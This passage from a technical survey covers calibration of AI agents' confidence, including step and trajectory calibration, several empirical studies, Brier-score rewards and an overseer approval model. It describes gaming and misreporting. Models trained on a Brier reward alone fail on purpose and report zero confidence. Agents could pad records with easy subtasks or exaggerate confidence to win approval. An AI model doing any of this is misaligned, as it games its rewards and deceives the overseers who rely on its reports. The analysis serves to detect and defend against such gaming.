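Subsampled step calibration offers the best combination of these guarantees when many people will use the forecasts and their gains and losses are unknown. A low value means that people can safely follow the forecasts, though the forecasts may still be uninformative. Qiao and Zhao give a forecasting procedure that keeps the expected error on this measure within order √(log T/T) over T rounds, against any adversary and without any knowledge of the events. In each round, the procedure picks its forecast at random from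 at most two neighboring values.

An evaluator who knows a user's costs can use a simpler score, the user's average cost from following the forecasts. This is a proper scoring rule, so it is exactly truthful even when forecasts are made in sequence. Averaging this cost evenly over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score plus half the overall frequency of the event. The Brier score therefore suits an evaluator who cares about the average user, while step calibration limits the regret of the worst-off user.

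## Measuring the confidence of AI agents over multi-step tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the results. Its stated confidence can refer to a single step or to the whole trajectory (the full record of one run). Calibration on single steps does not guarantee calibration on whole runs, and current agents are usually overconfident about whole runs. The truthful measures described so far could help evaluators score this confidence, but several of their assumptions do not hold for agents.

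### Step confidence and trajectory confidence

Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent correctly gives each a 90 percent chance of succeeding. If the steps fail independently, the whole run succeeds with probability $0.9^5$, or 59 percent. If the failures always coincide, perhaps because they all come from one missing password, 90 percent of runs succeed. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, only 50 percent of runs succeed. The step confidences are calibrated in all three cases.

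Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define the two kinds of calibration separately. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step t achieves its own goal and $Y$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds. The agent states a confidence $c_t$ in step t, and a forecast $\hat R(h_t)$ of task success based on the history $h_t$ up to that point. Step calibration and trajectory calibration then require

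$$\Pr(Y_t=1\mid c_t=p)=p\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr\bigl(Y=1\mid \hat R(h_t)=r\bigr)=r .$$

The second condition must hold for each t separately, among the runs that get as far as step t.

Their first proposition states that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give a miscalibrated forecast for the whole task. The proof uses a two-step agent and a single fair coin flip that decides both steps. Each step has a 50 percent chance of success, so the product is 25 percent. If both steps succeed on heads, half of the runs succeed. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, no run succeeds.

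The second proposition measures the error in the product, assuming that a failed step always ruins the run. Let $p_k$ be the success rate of step k over all runs, $q_k$ its success rate over runs with no earlier failure, and $R$ the success rate of whole runs. Then $R$ is exactly the product of the $q_k$, and replacing each $p_k$ with $q_k$ one step at a time gives

$$R-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t=\sum_{k=2}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{t<k}q_t\Bigr)(q_k-p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{t>k}p_t\Bigr).$$

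The gaps in this sum depend on how strongly success at step k correlates with a clean record before it. If $\rho_k$ is that correlation and $R_{k-1}$ is the share of runs with a clean record, then

$$q_k-p_k=\rho_k\left(\frac{p_k\,(1-p_k)\,(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}\right)^{1/2} .$$

With $p_k=0.9$ and a correlation of 0.1, the gap is 0.03 when half of the runs are still clean and 0.09 when only a tenth are. Weak dependence between steps can therefore matter a lot in long runs.

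Agents often retry a failed command or abandon a bad plan, so a failed step need not ruin the run. An evaluator could count a step as successful whenever the task can still succeed after it. By that definition, a run succeeds only if every step does, but nobody can observe these labels during the run, and estimating them is as hard as forecasting the run's outcome.

Overconfidence in single steps can cause more error in the confidence for a whole task than dependence between steps does. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences to get a confidence for each chain. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the only condition where errors were measurably dependent, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.47 of the error in the product, and dependence accounted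 for about a tenth as much.

### Calibration error at checkpoints

An evaluator often has no labels for individual steps but knows whether the task succeeded. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the agent for its forecast of task success at several checkpoints in each run and compare every forecast with the final outcome. Their trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) is binned ECE computed on all of these pairs:

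$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl\lvert\bar Y_m-\bar R_m\bigr\rvert .$$

Here $n$ is the number of checkpoints, $n_m$ the number whose forecast falls in bin $m$, $\bar Y_m$ the share of those checkpoints that belong to successful runs, and $\bar R_m$ their average forecast. TC-ECE has the same incentive problems as binned ECE. Pooling the checkpoints also lets forecasts that are too low early in a run cancel forecasts that are too high later.

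Under the survey's protocol, the evaluator therefore also reports the signed gap at each step number, which is the average forecast minus the success rate among runs that reached that step. The evaluator computes confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, because all checkpoints in a run share one outcome. The protocol also includes the Brier score and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The evaluator then compares the agent with a baseline that forecasts from the step number alone.

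Lin and colleagues tried the protocol on two tasks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the agent had at most six steps to search for articles and answer. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the agent had up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Two models each answered 300 HotpotQA questions, and two others played 512 and 416 episodes of ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
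| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.717 | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.514 | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.317 | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Gemini answered more questions correctly than the older Qwen model but had twice the calibration error. The Qwen model had a modest TC-ECE of 0.125, even though its forecasts were 0.166 too low at the first step and 0.320 too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all checkpoints reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

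A plausible explanation for the late overconfidence on ALFWorld is that the agents did not lower their forecasts enough as runs went on. Successful runs usually end early, so a run that is still going near step 50 is probably failing. For the Qwen runs, the baseline that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own forecasts. For the Llama runs, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. The second figure is below 0.5, which means Llama tended to give higher forecasts to runs that failed than to runs that succeeded.

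Recalibrating the Llama forecasts reduced their TC-ECE to less than 0.001. But the recalibrated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498, and their Brier score of 0.098 matched that of a constant forecast of 11 percent, the share of checkpoints that belong to successful runs. That share is low because failed runs last longer and contribute more checkpoints. These uninformative forecasts would have ranked first by calibration error alone among the methods that Lin and colleagues compared on these runs.

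ALFWorld also provides a test of the second proposition, because its built-in planner shows whether each action moved the agent farther from the goal. Multiplying the Qwen agent's step success rates over 20 steps gives 49.0 percent, but 62.2 percent of its runs were still free of errors at that point. The proposition predicts a gap in this direction when success at one step makes success at the next more likely, as it did here. The same agent was underconfident about its individual steps, so an evaluator could not have inferred the calibration of one kind of confidence from the other.

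The first wrong action came about a third of the way into the affected Qwen runs and a fifth of the way into the Llama runs. Both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in that action. The agents later got back to where they had been in about 60 percent of these runs, but 10 percent or fewer succeeded, because the detour used up too much of the step budget.

### Predicting success from the full record

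An evaluator need not rely on what an agent says about itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a separate predictor on the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words during a run. They summarized each trajectory in 48 numbers of four kinds:

- changes in confidence from one step to the next
- fluctuations in confidence within a step
- confidence at the first and last steps
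- the number of steps and their length

A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48, and a "reduced" version drops those that contribute little.

The method was tested on eight datasets, with at most 500 tasks from each. Three contain factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four test difficult reasoning (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam), and GAIA contains open-ended tasks for general assistants. The agents solved the tasks by writing and running Python code. Another language model judged whether the final answers were correct, and it agreed with human experts in 90 to 95 percent of the cases checked.

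The table gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in that order, for three of the datasets. The middle column uses the average probability of the words in the last step, rescaled with one fitted number.

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Last-step word probabilities | Trajectory features, reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.196 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.178 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.140 / 0.752 |
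| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.523 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.258 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.213 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 / 0.531 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.278 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.090 / 0.644 |

The largest drop in ECE was on Humanity's Last Exam, but much of that gain could come from the predictor learning only that the tasks are hard. AUROC barely improved there, and a constant forecast of 10 percent would also have a Brier score of 0.090 if a tenth of the runs succeeded. On SimpleQA and GPQA, ECE fell and AUROC rose, so the features must separate successes from failures better than the agent's own statements do.

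Zhang and colleagues also compared logistic regression with five more flexible methods, including neural networks that read the raw probabilities. With 100 to 400 training runs from SimpleQA, logistic regression had lower average error and varied much less from one sample to another.

Their predictor did not always transfer to new tasks. When they trained it on SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.070, better than the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA directly. But when they applied the SimpleQA-trained predictor to GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 from direct training. A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 from direct training.

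Zhang and colleagues trained a general predictor on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, against 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA, and they present this as the best calibration on the benchmark. But the predictor trained on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). With only 165 tasks, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance if its forecasts filled ten bins equally and about half of the runs succeeded. I would therefore trust the Brier score here. They also used ECE as one of three criteria for tuning their method, which gives it some advantage when they compare methods by ECE.

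### How well current agents predict their own success

Overconfidence is the most consistent finding across recent studies. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their successes better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so poor decisions came mainly from overestimating those chances.

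*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. It could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
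| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help these agents tell successes from failures. Forecasts made beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. When they asked the reviewer to look for bugs first, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for the GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For the GPT model, looking for bugs only lowered all the forecasts by a similar amount, and a standard statistical rescaling reduced the ECE to 0.01 without a bug search.

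In the forecasts made during the attempt, ECE again improved without better information. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 37 percent at the halfway point. Its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude had become more pessimistic about successful and unsuccessful attempts alike, which happened to bring its forecasts closer to the low success rate.

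Smaller models are worse at such forecasts. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal, then had them attempt each task 32 times. The large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one of the two benchmarks, the smaller models also had worse Brier scores, between 0.30 and 0.40 against 0.21 for GLM-5.2. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 attempts and Qwen in none, an error that a single attempt per task would have revealed far less clearly.

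Agents that search the web can judge their work much better at the end of a run than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models and found that confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no signal tested exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. Confidence midway often referred to a line of search that the agent later abandoned for another. Agents switched in this way in 87 percent of runs on one benchmark.

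The difference from the coding agents may come from the evidence available at the end of the task. An agent looking for a fact can find a page that confirms its answer, while the reviewers in the coding study could not run the tests that decided success. If so, evaluators should not assume that a model's calibration on one kind of task will carry over to another.

### One agent log under three measures

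As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an application of SSCE, ATB or the thresholded measures of Gokul and colleagues to language-model agents. The studies above use ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. SSCE averages smooth calibration error over random subsets of rounds, and an invented log illustrates what it would add. In the log, a coding agent tries to fix a bug in six steps, but its edit in the third step misses a case, so the task fails.

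| Step | Action | Confidence in the step | Did the step work? | Forecast of task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reproduce the bug | 0.9 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 2 | Find the faulty function | 0.9 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 3 | Edit the function | 0.9 | No | 0.7 |
| 4 | Write a new test | 0.6 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 5 | Run the existing tests | 0.9 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 6 | Resolve a merge conflict | 0.6 | Yes | 0.9 |

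The following table gives the values of the three measures for the step confidences. The last column gives the average each measure would have if 0.9 and 0.6 were the true probabilities.

| Measure | Observed | Average if the stated probabilities were true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.233 | 0.183 |
| Average squared error | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| SSCE | 0.087 | 0.091 |

The ECE is 0.233, not far above the 0.183 that a truthful agent would average on a record this short. The failed edit accounts for 0.81 of the total squared error of 1.16, which makes the specific mistake easy to identify. SSCE is close to its expected value and shows no sign of miscalibration, partly because the errors at 0.6 and 0.9 offset each other. SSCE also protects against corrections of past errors, but this makes no visible difference in a single run.

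The forecasts of task success look much worse, with an ECE of 0.75, an average squared error of 0.572 and an SSCE of 0.375. But all six forecasts concern the same outcome. If the first forecast of 0.6 was correct, the task would still fail in four runs out of ten, and in those runs every forecast above zero would count as too high. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that the agent is overconfident.

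### Where agents depart from the theory

The guarantees for sequential forecasts assume that reports do not influence outcomes. An agent's actions do influence outcomes, but the guarantees still hold as long as those actions don't depend on what the agent reports. An evaluator can then treat the agent's behavior and its environment together as the source of the outcomes, and the true probability is the chance of success given how the agent will actually behave.

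The guarantees fail if someone uses the agent's confidence reports to control the run. Li and colleagues, for instance, recommend restarting a search when the agent's final confidence is low. If the evaluator then scores only the runs that were not restarted, the agent can keep a bad run from being scored by reporting low confidence. Lin and colleagues advise turning off such control during evaluation or correcting for the checkpoints it removes.

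The Brier score makes it optimal for an agent to report its chance of success truthfully, but it doesn't prevent the agent from changing that chance to get a better score. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success has an expected squared error of 0.25 if it tries and reports truthfully, but it can reduce the error to zero by failing on purpose and reporting a zero percent chance.

Success is often known only at the end of a run, or after a person has reviewed the work. This delay limits an agent's ability to correct for past errors, because without seeing outcomes it does not know which way to adjust its later reports. If the evaluator withholds all results until the last report, the situation resembles the batch setting. Withholding results does not fully prevent these adjustments, because an agent can often guess the result from error messages and tests. An agent that remembers the results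 of earlier tasks is back in the sequential setting.

A different problem arises when an agent forecasts the same outcome several times during a run. All the errors in that run have the same sign, since every forecast is too low if the task succeeds and too high if it fails. The agent therefore cannot cancel one forecast's error with another from the same run, but it can offset the imbalance in a later run, where each checkpoint gives it another chance to do so.

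Repeated forecasts also make a record look longer than it is. The thresholds of Gokul and colleagues allow for chance errors of order 1/√T, which assumes a separate outcome for each report. Suppose an agent repeats the same truthful forecast at ten checkpoints in each of 30 unrelated runs, each with a 50 percent chance of success. It makes 300 reports on only 30 outcomes, so its typical chance error is about 0.09, rather than the 0.03 expected with 300 separate outcomes. A threshold should therefore depend on the number of runs rather than the number of reports. ATB, the exactly truthful measure for the batch setting, also loses its guarantee when several forecasts share an outcome.

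Finally, most runs are short, while completeness and soundness concern long records. The HotpotQA runs with the Qwen model averaged 3.2 steps. With a threshold of $T^{-1/4}$, the measure of Gokul and colleagues ignores any smooth calibration error up to 0.38 in a 50-step run. Pooling runs lowers the threshold, but not enough at the scale of current studies. For 100 tasks with one forecast each, it is still 0.32. The forecasts for GPT-5.2-Codex after its attempts were too high by 0.38 on average, and subtracting the threshold would leave only 0.06 of that gap. The constant in the guarantee for SSCE is also far too large for the guarantee to be useful for records of this size.

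### Improving a record with easy subtasks

Many agents divide a task into subtasks themselves, which lets them choose the events an evaluator scores. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence for each of 40 difficult subtasks and succeeds in 28. It was overconfident, since 90 percent of 40 is 36. The agent then adds 80 trivial subtasks, such as creating a folder or listing its contents, and reports 0.9 for each although success is certain. It has now succeeded in 108 of 120 subtasks, or 90 percent, which matches its reported confidence.

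| Record | ECE | Average squared error | SSCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 difficult subtasks | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| With 80 easy subtasks reported at 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| With 80 easy subtasks reported at 1 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.033 |

Adding easy subtasks improves all three measures, although the agent is no better at judging difficult work. The squared error is still lower when the agent truthfully reports 1 for the easy subtasks instead of 0.9, but adding those subtasks lowers the error by far more. The truthfulness guarantees don't prevent this, because they compare different reports about the same events and don't cover a forecaster that selects the events.

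This possibility is an inference from the formulas, and none of the agent studies discussed here reports an agent doing it. It doesn't require intent to deceive, because a model that breaks its work into many small steps will have a better-looking record than one that uses a few large steps, even if both are equally overconfident about the hard parts.

An evaluator can prevent the problem by choosing the tasks in advance and asking for one forecast per task before any attempt begins. ATB is then exactly truthful if the tasks are unrelated. A separate forecaster, as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, also cannot change the outcomes.

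In that study, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before its attempts averaged 99 percent, but 22 percent of the attempts succeeded. A gap of that size over 100 tasks gives an ATB of at least 0.30, whatever the individual forecasts were. If the tasks succeeded or failed independently, truthful forecasts would have an average ATB of at most 0.0025, so 100 tasks are easily enough for ATB to detect overconfidence of this size.

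## When an agent's reward or approval depends on its reported confidence

A calibration measure can distort forecasts only if someone acts on the score. If researchers compute ECE once and publish it, the model can't adapt to it. If developers train several versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest ECE, no version adapts either, but they may keep one that withholds information. If the score is the reward in training, every update moves the model towards forecasts that score better. A deployed agent may also gain permission to act, or some other benefit besides its score, by reporting high confidence, and no truthful measure removes that incentive.

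The model a developer selects can depend on the evaluation measure, even when every candidate had an incentive to report truthfully. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a forecasting model trained on different proper scoring rules, using 965 held-out questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, while the version trained on logarithmic loss had the lowest ECE. A developer who selected by ECE would therefore reject the version that better distinguished events that happened from those that didn't.

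### Training with a Brier-score reward

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned the most. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Its average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew.

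Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term. The model answers a question and states a confidence r. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z-(r-z)^2 .$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct, truthfully reporting r = p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

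They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. They also tested it on six other datasets.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
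| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was wrong 37 percent of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier term reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained with it had learned more than its average success rate, since it scored better than the Brier score of 0.24 and AUROC of 0.50 it would get by always reporting 62 percent. Its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar datasets, but still better than the other two models'.

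Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They therefore reward the words of the reasoning separately from the words that state the confidence. The confidence reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on how close the stated confidence is to the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of training on correctness alone and was 4.3 percent higher than with the reward of Damani and colleagues.

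This is the closest published experiment to training on the calibration gap itself. If a model succeeds with probability p and reports confidence r, the expected absolute gap between r and a single outcome is p + r(1 − 2p). When p is above 1/2, the model minimizes this gap by reporting certainty. Comparing r with the success rate over several attempts largely avoids this problem. For example, with p = 0.9 and eight attempts, the best report is 7/8.

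As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a training run that uses ECE itself as the reward. The theory predicts that such a model would learn to pool, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives a similar warning about binned calibration errors.

A proper reward does not guarantee a calibrated model, because the training algorithm may fail to find the reports that maximize it. In *EmoCaliber* (2025), a model that identified emotions in images became severely overconfident when trained with the Brier term of Damani and colleagues, with most reports above 0.9. *EmoCaliber* attributes this to a step in the algorithm that rescales rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If a group contains two correct answers with confidences of 0.90 and 0.88, their Brier rewards differ by only 0.004, but rescaling gives this difference as much weight as one between confidences of 0.90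 and 0.10. Removing this step and switching to a logarithmic reward solved the problem.

### Do models exploit the reward?

Language models have learned to exploit rewards that depend on their reported confidence by giving wrong answers, not by misstating their confidence. When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. An agent can do the same by failing a task on purpose and reporting zero confidence that it will succeed.

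Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this behavior in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, where they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets under different rewards. When the reward was the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. The table shows accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
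| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Brier alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Doubling the Brier term changes the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 1/2. On such questions the model earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Consistent with this calculation, accuracy fell by about half on the hard questions but by only a sixth on the easy ones. In some responses the model wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0.

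The model did not always exploit the incentive. With the doubled term, accuracy on one mathematics dataset fell to nearly zero, but on another it hardly changed, even for problems the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will learn the strategy during training.

ECE would not have revealed the problem. On the easy HotpotQA questions, the model trained on the Brier score alone had an ECE of 0.005. The model with the doubled term had an ECE of 0.016 and the one with the ordinary term had 0.042, so selecting by ECE would have favored the less accurate model.

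These results don't show that a model planned to cheat, since training reinforces whatever responses get more reward. The stated confidences were also close to the truth. The model got more reward by changing the event it was predicting. None of these experiments showed a language model pooling its forecasts or correcting past errors to improve a calibration score.

The Brier score is safer as the only reward when the model cannot choose which event it forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast news events. In one version, a missing forecast earned −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5, so the model could not gain by omitting a forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) applied the same reward to agents that search the web before forecasting, and their ECE fell over successive days of training. But forecasts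 can drift towards 0 or 100 percent if this kind of training goes on too long, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). For question answering, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) fixes the event by rewarding only the confidence in an answer the model has already given.

### Approval as a second reward

A coding agent that reports high confidence may get permission to change a program without review. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze an agent that values both accuracy and approval. The agent knows the probability p that its proposed action will succeed and reports r. An overseer then approves the action with probability q(r). Under the Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximize

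$$\gamma\,q(r)-\beta\,(r-p)^2,$$

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight on accuracy. The squared term is the expected cost of misreporting.

The overseer receives $u_s$ if an approved action succeeds, $u_f$ if it fails and $u_d$ if a person handles the task instead. Approval is worthwhile when p is above the break-even probability

$$p_{\min}=\frac{u_d-u_f}{u_s-u_f}.$$

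In Lovén and Tarkoma's running example, the break-even probability is 0.4 and γ/β is 0.09. Payoffs of 6 for success, −4 for failure and 0 for referral would give this break-even point. The agent will exaggerate its confidence by up to 0.3 to gain approval, since 0.3² = 0.09.

Suppose the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, which would be the right threshold if reports were truthful. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success loses 0.04 in expected score by reporting 0.4, but gains approval worth 0.09. As a result, every agent with at least a 10 percent chance of success gets approval.

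A gentler rule does not solve the problem. If the approval probability rises linearly with the report, with slope b, the agent's best report away from the ends of the scale is

$$r=p+\frac{b\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

Under a linear rule, every agent exaggerates by the same amount, so the overseer could subtract that amount and recover the truth. But no linear rule can sort agents perfectly, because that requires never approving agents below the break-even probability of 0.4 and always approving those above it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best rule is therefore never linear, as long as approval is not too valuable to the agent. Truthful reporting is optimal for every agent only if the rule ignores the report, and such a rule cannot sort agents.

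The word "endogeneity" in the title refers to the overseer creating the incentive to misreport by choosing the rule that leads to the best decisions. Lovén and Tarkoma use "calibration" to mean that an agent reports its own belief, which is closer to truthfulness as defined here than to a match between reports and long-run frequencies.

### The reserve report

The overseer can still make the right decisions by raising the bar. Lovén and Tarkoma define the reserve report $r_0$ as the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would pay as much for exaggerating as approval is worth:

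$$(r_0-p_{\min})^2=\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In the example, $r_0$ = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The table shows the agent's best report under each bar.

| True chance of success | Best report, bar at 0.4 | Approval? | Best report, bar at 0.7 | Approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.20 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.35 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
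| 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |

With the bar at 0.7, an agent with a 35 percent chance would have to exaggerate by 0.35, and the penalty of 0.1225 would outweigh the benefit of approval. An agent with a 50 percent chance exaggerates by 0.2 and takes a penalty of 0.04. The overseer therefore approves exactly the requests it would have approved if it had known each p. If all values of p are equally likely, the overseer gains an average of 1.8 per request with the bar at 0.7 and 1.35 with the bar at 0.4.

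The reports remain miscalibrated. All agents with chances of success between 0.4 and 0.7 report 0.7, but they succeed only 55 percent of the time on average. Someone who knows this can correct a report of 0.7 to 0.55, but cannot tell an agent with a 0.42 chance from one with a 0.68 chance.

In the example, the sorting is still perfect if the probability of approval rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7, rather than jumping at a single bar. This rise has a slope of 20/3. No rule with a smaller maximum slope can sort perfectly, but the loss is small if the slope is only slightly smaller.

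The reserve depends on the scoring rule, the break-even point and γ/β, but not on how common good agents are. The overseer must know γ/β, which may be hard to measure in a trained model, but moderate errors reduce the average gain only slightly here. If the overseer assumes a ratio of 0.09 but the true ratio is 0.16, it sets the bar at 0.7 and approves agents down to 0.3, and the average gain falls from 1.8 to 1.75.

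The larger assumption is that agents exaggerate only when they benefit from it. If they always report their true confidence, the 0.7 bar excludes those between 0.4 and 0.7, and the average gain falls to 1.35. If weak agents exaggerate even when it harms them, they get approval for actions that should be refused.

### Why a truthful measure does not protect an approval rule

The guarantees for truthful calibration measures assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. If it also wants approval, the penalty for misreporting has to outweigh the approval gained in order to keep it honest, but calibration measures can make that penalty very small or zero.

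Suppose half of an agent's requests have a 50 percent chance of success and half have a 90 percent chance. The overseer breaks even at 0.6, and approval is worth 0.01 relative to accuracy, so the reserve under the Brier score is 0.7. Raising a report from 0.5 to 0.7 would worsen the agent's expected Brier score by 0.04, which is more than approval is worth, so the agent reports truthfully and the overseer refuses the weaker requests. An agent scored by ATB can instead report 0.7 for every request and get them all approved. This doesn't worsen its expected ATB, because 0.7 is the average of the true probabilities.

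Occasional exaggeration also carries little penalty. If an agent makes 100 reports and raises one from 0.2 to 0.7, its expected average Brier score increases by 0.0025, but its expected ATB increases by only 0.000025. Under the thresholded measure of Gokul and colleagues, with the weight used earlier for 10,000 rounds, an agent that stays below the threshold receives only a tenth of the ordinary Brier penalty.

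An overseer who bases permission on confidence should therefore score each request with a proper scoring rule and keep the calibration measure for monitoring. Even then, the reports will be truthful only if the agent gains nothing from approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that deducting exactly γ, the agent's gain from approval, whenever it gets approval would restore truthfulness, but this is impossible if the agent's reward was fixed during training and there is nothing else to deduct from.

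### Deciding whether to act or refer

High stakes make the reserve harder to use. Suppose an agent reads medical scans and either issues a result itself or refers the case to a radiologist. Compared with referral, a correct automatic result gains one unit and an error loses nine, so the break-even probability is 0.9. No report can exceed 1, so an agent whose true confidence is 0.9 faces an expected Brier penalty of at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for exaggerating. If approval is worth more to the agent than this loss of accuracy, no bar under the Brier score sorts the cases correctly.

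With the earlier ratio of 0.09, even requiring a reported confidence of 1 lets the agent act whenever its chance of being right is at least 70 percent. At 70 percent, acting is worse than referral by two units on average. Developers can reduce this risk by making approval less rewarding in training or giving accuracy more weight.

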